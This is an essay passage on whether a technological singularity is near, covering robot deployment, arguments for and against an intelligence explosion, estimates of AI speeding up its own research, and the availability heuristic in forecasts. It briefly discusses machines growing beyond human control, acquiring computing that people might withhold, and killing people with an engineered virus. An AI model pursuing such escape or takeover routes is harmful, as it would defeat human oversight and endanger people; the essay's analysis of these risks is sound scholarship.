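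Language models count against the idea that a machine needs its own body to learn about the physical world. They can estimate how far a person can throw a Frisbee, though they have never thrown one. The models borrow this experience from text written by people with bodies, as a defender of embodiment could point out. But if borrowed experience is enough, a machine doesn't need a body of its own.

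Children with severe spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles, may never crawl or walk, yet they generally develop normal intelligence. This suggests that intelligence can develop without normal movement, but it is weaker evidence about the role of the senses, because these children can still see, hear and feel.

Knowledge that people rarely write down may matter for some kinds of intellectual work. An engineer who designs hand tools, for example, may well need to know how a tool feels when it's about to slip. This could delay a machine that does the full range of intellectual tasks, but nobody has shown that it would delay machines that can do most of them.

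### How quickly machines spread

The last error in Brooks's list is expecting new machines to spread as fast as new software. In his essay for MIT Technology Review, he points out that distributing another copy of a program costs almost nothing, so a company like Facebook can release new features almost hourly. Each new piece of hardware costs money, and owners keep it for as long as it works. The US Air Force, for example, expected to fly bombers built in the early 1960s until at least 2040.

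Factories were Brooks's best example. Even new ones ran on programmable logic controllers, which manufacturers introduced in 1968 to replace electromechanical relays. Technicians still programmed these controllers as if they were networks of relays. Changing the order of operations in a factory usually took consultants weeks of work, followed by rewiring. One big maker of the equipment told Brooks that it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years.

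Robots can be slow to spread because owners replace their machines gradually. If a type of machine lasts twenty years and owners replace a twentieth of their stock each year, half of the old machines will still be running in ten years, even if every replacement from today onwards is a robot. Real buyers would probably take longer, because they would wait to see whether the robots worked.

Brooks used a forecast in MarketWatch to show how far expectations had outrun actual progress in robotics. According to the forecast, robots would cut the number of grounds and maintenance workers in the United States from one million to 50,000 within 10 to 20 years. He said there were no robots in those jobs and had been no realistic demonstrations of any. This was a little harsh, because robot lawnmowers had been cutting private lawns since the 1990s, but mowing is only a small part of the job. Someone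 still had to invent machines for the rest and then persuade thousands of employers to buy them.

In the longer version of the essay, Brooks marks which predictions each error distorts. He links slow deployment to predictions about the singularity but not to those about AGI, which seems right. A factory owner who keeps an old controller delays the effects of a thinking machine on his factory, but he doesn't stop anyone from inventing one.

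The argument is also much weaker for AI that people can use on computers they already own. ChatGPT needed no new equipment in the home or office, and by a common estimate it had 100 million users within about two months. Office work could therefore change long before farming or construction. Companies that build humanoid robots hope to avoid part of the delay too, because a robot shaped like a person can use existing stairs, doors and tools, although customers would still have to buy the robots.

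### Driverless cars and humanoid robots in 2026

Driverless cars took more than thirty years to go from demonstration to routine use. In 1987 a van from Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich drove itself for 20 kilometres on a public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour. In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States, steering itself most of the way. Brooks thinks people began to see such cars as practical only after DARPA's Urban Challenge of 2007. Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless-car project, opened driverless rides to the general public in the Phoenix area in 2020.

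Waymo now provides hundreds of thousands of ordinary paid rides a week in several American cities, with nobody in the driver's seat. The cars keep to areas the company has prepared for, and staff can advise a car remotely when its software cannot resolve a situation. The fleet is still only a few thousand cars, or roughly one or two in every hundred thousand of the more than 280 million vehicles registered in the United States. A forecaster's claim that driverless cars have arrived and a sceptic's claim that they have hardly spread could both be true.

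Driving is also easier than most physical work in one important way, because a car has to avoid touching things. Cooking, nursing and plumbing consist largely of touching things, often soft or slippery ones, with the right amount of force. The robots of 2015 had a lot of trouble with this, and success in driving doesn't show that the problem is close to being solved.

Humanoid robots have far fewer routine jobs. Guo (2025), in *We Are Not There Yet*, reports that Agility's robot Digit was handling empty plastic boxes in Amazon warehouses, and that Boston Dynamics' Atlas can put objects on shelves, dance and do backflips. Digit's work is better evidence of usefulness than Atlas's backflips because a customer wanted the boxes moved.

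On Science Friday, the journalist James Vincent compared a backflipping robot to a blind gymnast, because it can perform the moves perfectly but can't adapt to its surroundings. He added that a person with a virtual-reality headset might be controlling the robot, and that companies looking for investment show only their best clips. Still, he thought robotics had made breakthroughs of a kind it hadn't seen for ten years.

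In late 2025, demonstrations of the home robot Neo still depended on human operators. Figure AI and Apptronik, two American companies that make humanoids for factories, reportedly had only one or two robots each on factory floors at any time, mostly doing menial work. Chinese makers had shipped thousands, but many went to laboratories, schools and shows.

Atkeson and colleagues noticed in 2015 that robots which performed convincingly in their makers' videos often did badly when someone else controlled the test. A video is therefore much weaker evidence than a few months of paid work, especially if it doesn't show how many attempts the robot needed or whether anyone helped it.

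None of this rules out a physical upheaval by 2045. If there were 10,000 humanoids in the world at the end of 2025 and the number doubled every year, there would be a billion by about 2042. But that would take seventeen doublings in a row, and customers would have to find work for the additional robots each time.

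## Whether intelligent machines could improve themselves rapidly

Even if clumsy robots don't delay human-level AI, it won't necessarily lead to a singularity. The usual argument that it would is Good's intelligence explosion.

### The argument as premises

Good stated the argument in a few lines in 1965, and Chalmers gave a more careful version in 2010. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. People will build a machine that is better than they are at designing intelligent machines.
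2. A machine that is better at design by some factor can build a successor that is better again by a similar factor.
3. Each generation takes no longer than the last, and the machines don't run short of computing power, data or anything else they need.
4. No natural limit stops the improvement until machines are far above the human level.
5. Machines that are very good at designing machines will also be very good at most other intellectual work.
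6. So machines will far surpass people in nearly every intellectual field soon after the first one that out-designs its makers.

Chalmers calls the second premise the "proportionality thesis". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, describes the reasoning as mathematical induction: if every machine can build a slightly more capable one, enough generations will lead to superintelligence. If each generation were 10 per cent better than the last, machines would be a thousand times better after 73 generations. That would take six years at one generation a month, or more than seven centuries at one a decade.

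### Walsh's six objections

The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, raised six objections to the idea of an intelligence explosion. He expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years (about 2046 to 2056), but doubted that their intelligence would then grow exponentially. Yampolskiy had published a very similar list a year earlier, and he replied to both lists in a 2017 paper.

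Walsh's "fast thinking dog" argument is a reply to people who expect faster chips to make machines more intelligent. He argues that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has tried the experiment, and that with thousands of years of training a dog might play a decent game. That is very speculative, and an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on it. By the time an explosion could start, the machine can already design machines. Running it a hundred times faster would let it do a century of thinking in a year, which is different from speeding up an animal that can't do the work.

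Walsh calls his next objection "anthropocentric". Writers such as Bostrom treat the human level as a tipping point, but Walsh sees human intelligence as one point on a spectrum that starts with the cockroach. He asks whether the threshold is an average person or the cleverest person who ever lived. Some reply that humans are special because they alone can design new intelligence. Walsh thinks this is circular, since it assumes we are clever enough to build a machine that can start the explosion.

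Yampolskiy's answer relies on the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a person with unlimited time and paper could calculate exactly what a computer can. This doesn't help much, because an ordinary laptop is also a general-purpose computer and doesn't redesign itself. A better reason to care about the human level is that people do the research now. Once a program can do a good researcher's job, a company can run as many copies as its chips allow. That would give AI research a large boost, but it wouldn't necessarily lead to further boosts.

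Walsh considers his "meta-intelligence" objection one of the strongest. He argues that being good at a task is different from being able to improve your ability to do it. By 2016 neural networks recognised speech much better than before, but it was people, not the networks, who had improved deep learning, and they had found it difficult. People also find it far easier to learn a particular skill than to become better at learning in general. Yampolskiy replies that a machine better than people at everything would by definition be better at AI research too. Still, he thinks the meta-intelligence objection is probably Walsh's best, because nobody knows how much intelligence can be improved. AI systems have since begun to do a good deal of AI research, so the disagreement is now about how much difference this makes.

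The "diminishing returns" objection challenges the proportionality thesis. Walsh points out that a system could improve itself forever without becoming much more intelligent. If it gains half its original intelligence in the first generation, and half the previous gain in each later one, its intelligence is 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which never exceeds 2. Yampolskiy answers with another series, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, in which the gains also shrink but the total eventually passes any number. However, it grows extremely slowly, taking more than 12,000 terms to reach 10. Even growth without a ceiling could therefore look like very little progress, unless the generations also became much shorter.

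Walsh's last two objections are that physics limits any machine and that complex systems sometimes have limits of their own. For example, primates' brain size correlates with the size of their social groups, which suggests that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Intelligence might have a similar limit, though Walsh admits he has no reason to think we are close to it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Bostrom's estimate that a machine could think up to a million times faster than a person, which would put the physical limits far above human speed.

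Walsh also points out that no program can solve certain mathematical problems, and that others get harder so quickly as they get bigger that even exponential growth in computing power can't keep up. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that such results mostly concern exact solutions to the worst cases. The travelling salesman problem, a standard example, is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, and it quickly gets much harder as cities are added. Yet researchers have found the best route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million that is within 0.05 per cent of the best possible length. Walsh had conceded that AI often works with rough methods, but said some problems are hard even to approximate well. That is true, but a machine doesn't have to solve every problem to be much better than people at designing AI.

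### More than one kind of intelligence

Kelly objects that "more intelligent than a human" has no single meaning. On his website The Technium, he points out that a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and that a pocket calculator is already far better than people at arithmetic. He thinks every mind combines different abilities and is stronger in some than in others.

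Kelly's point makes it hard to say what would increase in an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't rule one out. Chalmers had noted in 2010 that the argument requires only one ability that helps to increase itself, such as skill at AI research. Kelly's point matters more for the premise that other abilities will improve along with it.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model this possibility economically in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They separate the "narrow" capabilities that help AI research from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Better algorithms alone might let machines surpass people at improving algorithms, while a shortage of data holds them back elsewhere. Machines could then solve famous problems in mathematics but progress slowly in messier work. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near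 term than a broad one.

### Naam's square law

In two 2014 guest posts for the science-fiction writer Charlie Stross, Naam argued that the difficulty of designing a mind grows faster than the mind's intelligence. He compared the problem with computational chemistry, which has stayed difficult although a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s. Even the fastest methods in that field need four times as much work when the problem doubles in size. Hertling (2014) praised the posts but disagreed with them in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*.

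Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind is the square of its intelligence, and a human team at level 1 has built a machine at level 2 that can do twice as much design work as the team. A mind twice as hard to design as one at level 1 has a level of √2, or about 1.4. The machine's successor would therefore be only 70 per cent as intelligent as the machine, and there would be no intelligence explosion.

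This example mistakenly assumes that a team at level 1 can design only minds at level 1, although the team has just built one at level 2. In his second post, Naam instead assumes that a mind at level 1 can create one at level 2. Level 2 has a difficulty of 4, so the machine, which does twice as much work, can manage a difficulty of 8. Its successor is at level √8, or about 2.8, which is 41 per cent better than the machine. Later generations reach 3.4 and 3.7, and approach 4 without passing it.

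Other assumptions about the difficulty give quite different ceilings:

| Difficulty grows as | Level after five generations | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| the level itself | 32 | none |
| the level to the power 1.1 | 18 | 2,048 |
| the level to the power 1.5 | 6.1 | 8 |
| the square of the level | 3.8 | 4 |
| the cube of the level | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Naam was right that, in a model like this, intelligence approaches a limit whenever the difficulty of improving it rises faster than intelligence itself. But a limit of 2,048 times the human level would still be an enormous gain. Gwern likewise argues that Good and Vinge did not need intelligence to grow forever, only to grow beyond human control. Gwern also notes that the machine in Naam's first example would never build a successor 70 per cent as good as itself, since it could copy itself.

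Gwern's more important reply is that Naam holds the amount of computing fixed. In the square-law model, doubling computing power each generation is enough to keep intelligence doubling too. The machine would need twice its makers' resources to reach level 4, four times as much to reach level 8, and about a million times as much after twenty generations. Gwern thinks a capable machine could increase its computing power thousands or millions of times over. It would have to earn the money for this or make computing much cheaper, and people might refuse to let it have the chips.

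Gwern adds that a small advantage in ability can have large effects. By the usual rating formula, the best chess program of 2016 would win about 94 per cent of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If we ignore draws, it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. This is a good reason to expect a modest lead in intelligence to matter a lot, but it has little to do with how fast the lead would grow.

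### The strength of the loop

Walsh and Yampolskiy could each choose a series that suited their arguments because neither had measured how much one improvement helps with the next. Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate this. They ask whether AI could reach a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed.

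Their main feedback loop has two parts. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help researchers to find better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if

r × u × c > 1

The three quantities are:

- r, the percentage by which algorithms become more efficient for each 1 per cent increase in research effort. Both had been growing about threefold a year, so Cunningham and colleagues use 1.
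- c, the number of points a model gains on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. They use 6.5.
- u, the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on that index.

With these figures, the threshold for u is 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

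Nobody has measured u directly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. They compare this with early 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI on engineering tasks. The best models gained 16 index points between then and the survey, so a fourfold increase works out to about 9 per cent per point. That puts the strength of the loop at about 0.6, where 1 would be self-sustaining.

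The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If that range applied to Anthropic, u would be only 2 to 4 per cent, and the loop would have to become about four to seven times stronger.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. Suppose its strength is one half. Each 1 per cent of progress that comes from people and extra chips then leads to another 0.5 per cent, which leads to another 0.25 per cent, and so on. This is Walsh's series, which adds up to 2, so progress settles at twice its original pace. A strength of 0.9 would give ten times the original pace. The sum stays finite until the strength reaches 1.

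Cunningham and colleagues think the loop has been getting stronger, because the newest models help researchers much more than early ones did. It could weaken if AI improves only some parts of the work. For example, suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing. If AI makes one a hundred times more efficient but can't improve the other, training still needs just over half as much computing as before. Experiments could be another bottleneck, because automated researchers might have plenty of ideas but not enough chips to test them. One estimate is that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs, and most of the rest for experiments.

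Past research in other fields supports Naam's view that improvements get harder to find. But *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can still accelerate if enough people work in parallel and share what they learn. AI companies have also been using revenue and investment to buy more chips. This creates a second loop, which Cunningham and colleagues leave out of their calculation. They expect this loop to be slower, and it depends on investors and governments as well as engineers.

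### What the laboratories report

AI companies publish figures about AI's role in their own research, nearly all self-reported. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic said its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reported that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than its researchers 64 per cent of the time.

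These figures show that the companies use AI heavily, but more code or computing doesn't necessarily mean more progress. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes between AI doing more of the research and each improvement making further improvement easier. To measure this feedback loop, a company would have to report how much faster it makes useful discoveries with a slightly better model and everything else unchanged.

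In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects machines to eventually improve themselves without human help, but doubts that this will cause a runaway unless there is a major conceptual breakthrough. He also expects machines to far surpass people in fields such as formal mathematics, where a computer can check every answer.

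Much of Naam's evidence comes from the companies too. OpenAI's models completed only 86 per cent of research tasks without help, even when the tasks would take a person less than 15 minutes. Anthropic's chart shows its models collaborating on or leading more than 90 per cent of research tasks but completing none by themselves. Long projects contain many tasks. If a project had ten, each with an 86 per cent chance of success, and a single failure ruined it, the project would succeed only 22 per cent of the time. In practice people correct the mistakes, so the models can be very useful even though they still need supervision.

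Naam also saw no sign that AI progress had accelerated, according to a later summary in the economics blog Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* Contrary evidence came soon after, on 5 November, when METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

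According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration but considered this very uncertain. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, because they had answered with little thought and a person can write code much faster without speeding up the whole company. Researchers told METR that they still used AI mainly as an assistant.

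METR's estimate is compatible with a loop below the threshold. If AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which a loop with a constant strength of a little over 0.4 would eventually do. Naam's estimate implies a strength of only 0.1 to 0.2, which would speed progress up by 11 to 25 per cent, so METR's finding is evidence against his estimate if both measure roughly the same thing. But METR also found that AI's contribution was growing. The effects of recent improvements may not have fully appeared, in which case the loop is already stronger than 0.4.

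Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The acceleration is also harder for outsiders to see because METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress.

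METR may have overestimated the improvement because it used Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, which covers tasks with easily checked answers. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress within the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident about this and had changed its mind several times during the investigation.

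### What would settle it

Noahpinion describes two recent arguments about AI's future progress. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to become very good at AI research for the same reason it became good at mathematics, namely that a program can check its results and it can practise thousands of times. He adds that today's models already work about ten times as fast as people and never stop, so each automated researcher could do roughly fifty times as much work in a week as a human one. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each further unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find.

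Patel's comparison works best for research with quick, cheap tests, such as making a finished model run faster. It works less well for a new way of building models, because checking the idea may require an expensive training run, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. Some improvements also have a limit. If software already uses half of a chip's capacity, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast. Progress could therefore accelerate for a year or two while AI made the easier improvements, and then slow down.

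Garicano and Imas's finding doesn't rule out runaway improvement either. Progress can accelerate while costs rise, as long as better models increase useful research by more than enough to compensate. Evidence from when AI mostly assisted people also can't show what will happen once AI can do the entire job. Full automation would remove the shortage of human researchers, but the shortage of chips for experiments might then matter more.

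An accelerating loop of self-improvement could start before human-level AI arrives, because it only requires machines that are very good at AI research. The abilities they still lacked might follow quickly if better research could supply them. Kurzweil's schedule puts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity sixteen years later. A strong loop could shrink that gap to almost nothing, but if the loop is weak, machines could match people in 2029 and keep improving for decades without an intelligence explosion.

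## The availability heuristic and confident predictions of machine intelligence

Most people with an opinion about the singularity have never projected computing prices or estimated how fast machines could improve themselves. Some critics suspected that believers thought it likely mainly because they could easily picture it, having seen intelligent machines in films and read about clever programs in the news. Psychologists call this way of judging likelihood the availability heuristic.

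The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people often judge how common or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. This heuristic, or mental shortcut, usually works because we remember common things more easily than rare ones. It goes wrong when something else, such as vividness or publicity, makes the examples easy to remember.

### Letters, deaths and elections

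In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of a word. All five are more common in third place. An ordinary English text contains about twice as many words with K in third place as words that begin with K, but the words that begin with K come to mind more easily. Of the 152 people, 105 chose first place for most of the letters and 47 chose third. The median guess for every letter was that it came first twice as often as third. Paying people for accuracy in another version of the experiment made no difference.

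In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) gave pairs of causes of death to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, and asked which cause in each pair killed more people in the United States. Strokes killed nearly twice as many people as all accidents combined, but only about a fifth of each group chose strokes. Suicides outnumbered homicides by 1.3 to 1, but fewer than a third chose suicide.

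The researchers suspected that people overestimate dramatic deaths because they hear about them more. They went through 184 days of a local newspaper, which reported homicides almost ten times as often as suicides and never mentioned a death from diabetes. In a later experiment they warned people about the likely sources of error, but people still couldn't correct for them.

Both of these experiments asked about things that had already happened many times, whereas *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) tested predictions of a single future event. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then rated his victory as more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. Some students also had to explain the imagined result, but this made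 no further difference, so imagining it seems to have been enough.

His second experiment had a more mixed result. Students who imagined a good season for a college football team were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. Imagining an event can therefore change one forecast without changing a closely related one. It's hard to know what this implies for a forecast about 2045, which is much further off than an election and much less like anything the forecaster has seen.

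Psychologists later questioned how much the heuristic explains even in the standard cases. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, repeat an earlier objection that the five letters in the experiment were an unrepresentative sample. Of 20 English consonants, 12 are more common in first place than in third. Someone who knew only that most consonants are more common in first place would sensibly guess "first" every time, and would be wrong about all five letters.

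Sedlmeier and his colleagues tested a wider range of letters in German, comparing how common each was in first and second place in words. In an initial recall test, people came up with at least as many words with each letter in first place as in second. People who judged frequency by ease of recall should therefore never have said that a letter was more common in second place. But people's answers mostly followed the true frequencies, although they overestimated low frequencies and underestimated high ones.

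Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, compared four explanations of how people judge the frequency of deadly risks. Two fitted about equally well. In one, people use the availability heuristic and judge by the examples they recall. In the other, they have a fairly accurate sense of the frequencies but pull their estimates towards the average. Psychologists therefore can't always tell whether people are using the availability heuristic, even in studies where the psychologists choose the questions.

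None of these psychologists asked anyone about AI. In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could ask half of a group to imagine a human-level machine arriving in 2029 and the other half to imagine the year passing without one, then ask everyone how likely the arrival is. Without such a test, anyone who uses availability to explain belief in the singularity is extending findings about letters, deaths and elections to a different subject. The extension is plausible, but it is not an experimental result about AI forecasts.

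### A future that is easy to picture

Steven Pinker gave a very short version of the critique in IEEE Spectrum's 2008 special report. He saw no reason at all to believe in a coming singularity, and argued that being able to imagine a future doesn't make it likely or even possible. He had grown up with fantasies of domed cities, nuclear-powered cars and commuters wearing jet packs, none of which had arrived. He was describing the mistake that the availability heuristic would produce, though he did not mention the heuristic.

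Tversky and Kahneman had suggested how the mistake might arise. When an event seems unlike anything in the past, people can't count earlier cases, so they try to make up a story that leads from the present to the event. If a convincing story comes to mind, the event seems probable. Tversky and Kahneman also thought that people dwell on wonderful or terrible outcomes, which would make these outcomes seem likelier than they are. The singularity could be either, since Kurzweil hoped it would let him escape death and others feared it would kill everyone. This part of their paper is speculation that none of their ten studies tested.

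Pinker's examples show that a vivid picture of the future isn't enough, but not how often such pictures come true. People also imagined trips to the moon, video calls and pocket-sized computers long before anyone made them. We no longer think of these as fantasies because we have them. Jet packs come to mind as a typical futuristic promise partly because that promise hasn't been fulfilled.

Tversky and Kahneman describe a similar mistake by an imaginary doctor, who judges whether a depressed patient is likely to attempt suicide by recalling patients who did. The doctor should ask what proportion of all similar patients attempt suicide, counting the many who didn't and were therefore less memorable. Likewise, Pinker's list can't show how well imagination predicts technology, because it contains only failures. We would need to list the futures that people once found easy to picture and count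 how many arrived.

The failures also differ from machine intelligence in demand. Engineers could probably build a domed city, but hardly anyone has a good reason to pay for one, while companies have an excellent reason to pay for a machine that does intellectual work. Companies may still fail to build such a machine, but domed cities are a rather poor comparison.

### Examples from fiction

In *Not Built to Think About AI* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the institute later renamed MIRI, explicitly applied the availability heuristic to superintelligence. He argued that when people think about superhuman AI, they search their memory for examples, find only fictional ones, and then judge how probable a scenario is by how well it matches the films and books they remember.

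Muehlhauser thought that films were especially misleading because they have to be entertaining. In the *Terminator* films, a military AI called Skynet sends human-shaped robots to hunt down the survivors of a nuclear war. A superintelligence that really wanted to kill people could do it much more efficiently, for example with an engineered virus, but an audience wants a fight that either side could win. (Muehlhauser himself supports his account of the heuristic with the 1978 study of causes of death, though he says that suicide is twice as common as homicide, which overstates the ratio in the study's figures.)

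He complained about what people expect a superintelligence to do, and did not claim that films make them expect it too soon. He took the danger very seriously and wanted his readers to do the same. To use his point against predictions of early dates, a critic has to add that fiction also makes the arrival of such machines seem easy.

Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* comes close to describing the availability heuristic but doesn't name it. It calls the singularity a belief system based on science fiction, and points out that Vinge was a novelist who cited other science-fiction writers' stories in his 1993 paper. He used one of those stories as his example of a transformation that takes only hours.

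Its most interesting observation is that science fiction usually skips the invention of the intelligent machine. In Vinge's own novella *True Names*, an abandoned government security program gradually grows into a mind, which one character explains in a few paragraphs near the end. In the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, an American and a Soviet defence computer start to exchange messages and merge into a single mind within minutes. In *The Terminator*, Skynet "got smart", and in the second film this takes about 25 days.

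A story about machine intelligence is much easier to picture if it leaves out the research needed to build the machine. Anyone who remembers Skynet can recall a machine becoming self-aware without recalling the obstacles that would make a forecaster more cautious. If fiction does make early dates seem plausible, this is probably the best explanation.

Still, a resemblance between a forecast and a film doesn't show that the forecast came from the film. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion would be just as strong or weak if nobody had made a film about one. Vinge drew on fiction for his pictures of life after the singularity, but he based his dates largely on hardware. Fiction seems to have helped the idea spread rather than supplied the reasons for it.

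In MIT Technology Review, Brooks illustrated his "Hollywood scenarios" with the film *Bicentennial Man*, in which a walking, talking robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper. The film's writers imagined a humanoid servant in an otherwise unchanged world, without even a tablet computer.

Brooks thought that people who fear a hostile superintelligence make the same mistake by imagining that it will appear suddenly in today's world. He expected people to live first with many less capable machines, some of them merely annoying, and to change both the machines and the world as they went along.

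Tversky and Kahneman suggested in 1973 why people imagine the future this way. We find it very hard to follow several things that change and affect each other, so the stories that come to mind tend to change one obvious thing and hold the rest constant. Brooks doesn't mention their work, but his newspaper illustrates their point well.

The Hollywood mistake affects the third claim about the singularity, that the world will change beyond recognition, much more than it affects the predicted date of the first human-level machine. Someone could have far too simple a picture of life in 2045 and still be right about when that machine arrives. Brooks's reply also depends on progress being gradual. If machines can speed up their own improvement enough, the dangerous ones might arrive soon after the annoying ones.

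Brooks makes a related complaint about people who treat future technology as magic. He imagines showing an iPhone to Isaac Newton in the chapel of his Cambridge college. The phone glows, plays church music and displays Newton's own annotated copy of his *Principia*. Newton could not explain it, so he would not know its limits. He might think it would glow forever, because he would know nothing about electricity or recharging, and might even wonder whether it could turn lead into gold.

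Brooks argues that AGI is in the same position because nobody knows how to build it. People who told him he underestimated its power could claim anything, and no evidence could prove them wrong. The availability heuristic may contribute to this mistake, since people can't think of a machine's limits if nobody knows how it works.

But the same ignorance can make people underestimate a technology. Newton might expect the phone to make gold, but he would be unlikely to guess that it could tell him his exact position. If AGI's properties are completely unknown, as Brooks says, then so are its limits and how much work remains to build it. His argument is a good reason to distrust claims that AGI will have unlimited power, but it is no reason to expect AGI later rather than sooner.

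### Triumphs in the news

The critique can also apply to real machines. Newspapers report when a program such as AlphaGo beats a champion but rarely when a research project fails, so a reader judging how fast AI is improving will remember mostly successes. Brooks made a similar point when he wrote that headlines distort people's understanding of where AI is and how close it is to doing more. However, he was thinking mainly of ambiguous words such as "learning" and did not mention memory.

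Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments shows how fame can affect the way people judge numbers. They played people a recording of 39 names. In some versions, 19 of the names belonged to famous women and 20 to less famous men, and in others the sexes were reversed. One group tried to recall the names and remembered about 12 of the famous ones but only eight of the others. A second group judged whether the list had more men or more women. Of these 99 people, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

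If famous AI successes affect people's judgment the way famous names do, people will overestimate how common successes are. The 1978 study of causes of death seems to support this, because it linked people's errors to uneven newspaper coverage. But *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) found that this link is much weaker than psychologists had assumed.

The original researchers had never tested statistically whether people overestimate dramatic risks more than undramatic ones. Pachur did so with their data and with data from two similar studies, in Germany and Switzerland. In all three, the media greatly over-reported dramatic deaths, but people's estimates showed the same distortion only in the original American data. When he combined the three, the evidence favoured the conclusion that people's estimates have no such distortion. Other analyses suggested that, when judging risks,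 people think of deaths among their friends, relatives and acquaintances, and give less weight to deaths they know only from the media.

Pachur's finding weakens the argument that publicity alone makes AI seem more advanced than it is. If people can discount the news when they think about homicide, they might also discount it when they think about robots. But nearly everyone knows people who have died, while hardly anyone in 2015 had used an advanced AI system, so most people may have had to rely on the news. By 2026 many people had used chatbots and had seen them succeed and fail, although this experience could still be a poor guide to what the best systems can do.

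Memorable, well-publicised failures can also make the field look less advanced than it is. Hundreds of thousands of people watched robots fall over at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and many who remember Watson's victory on *Jeopardy!* also remember that the program placed Toronto in the United States.

### Other errors that look similar

Critics of hype often treat several different mistakes as one. The availability heuristic is easily confused with representativeness, another shortcut that Tversky and Kahneman studied, in which people judge probability by resemblance. Kahneman, Slovic and Tversky's *Judgment under Uncertainty* gives the example of a man called Steve, whose description sounds like a librarian's. People tend to conclude that he is probably a librarian, forgetting that there are many more farmers than librarians.

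People who expect human-level AI soon because they easily remember AlphaGo, Watson and ChatGPT are relying on availability, while those who expect it because a chatbot sounds like a person are relying on representativeness. Brooks's warning about confusing performance with competence mostly concerns representativeness.

Representativeness can also make a detailed story too convincing. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, describes an experiment with two groups of professional analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher estimates, though two events together can never be more probable than one of them alone. A forecaster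 who adds nanobots and mind uploading to a prediction of human-level AI may make the prediction more believable but less likely to be true.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what you already believe. Yudkowsky's example is an experiment in which people had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4 and 6. Many guessed that the numbers had to go up by two, tried more sets that did so, and confidently announced that rule. The numbers only had to increase, and about a fifth of people worked this out. Believers in the singularity who notice every breakthrough make the same mistake, as do sceptics who notice every blunder. The availability heuristic can mislead even someone who has no opinion yet.

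Overconfidence is being more certain than your evidence or record justifies. The availability heuristic is only one possible cause. A forecaster can also become overconfident by trusting an equation too much, without picturing anything.

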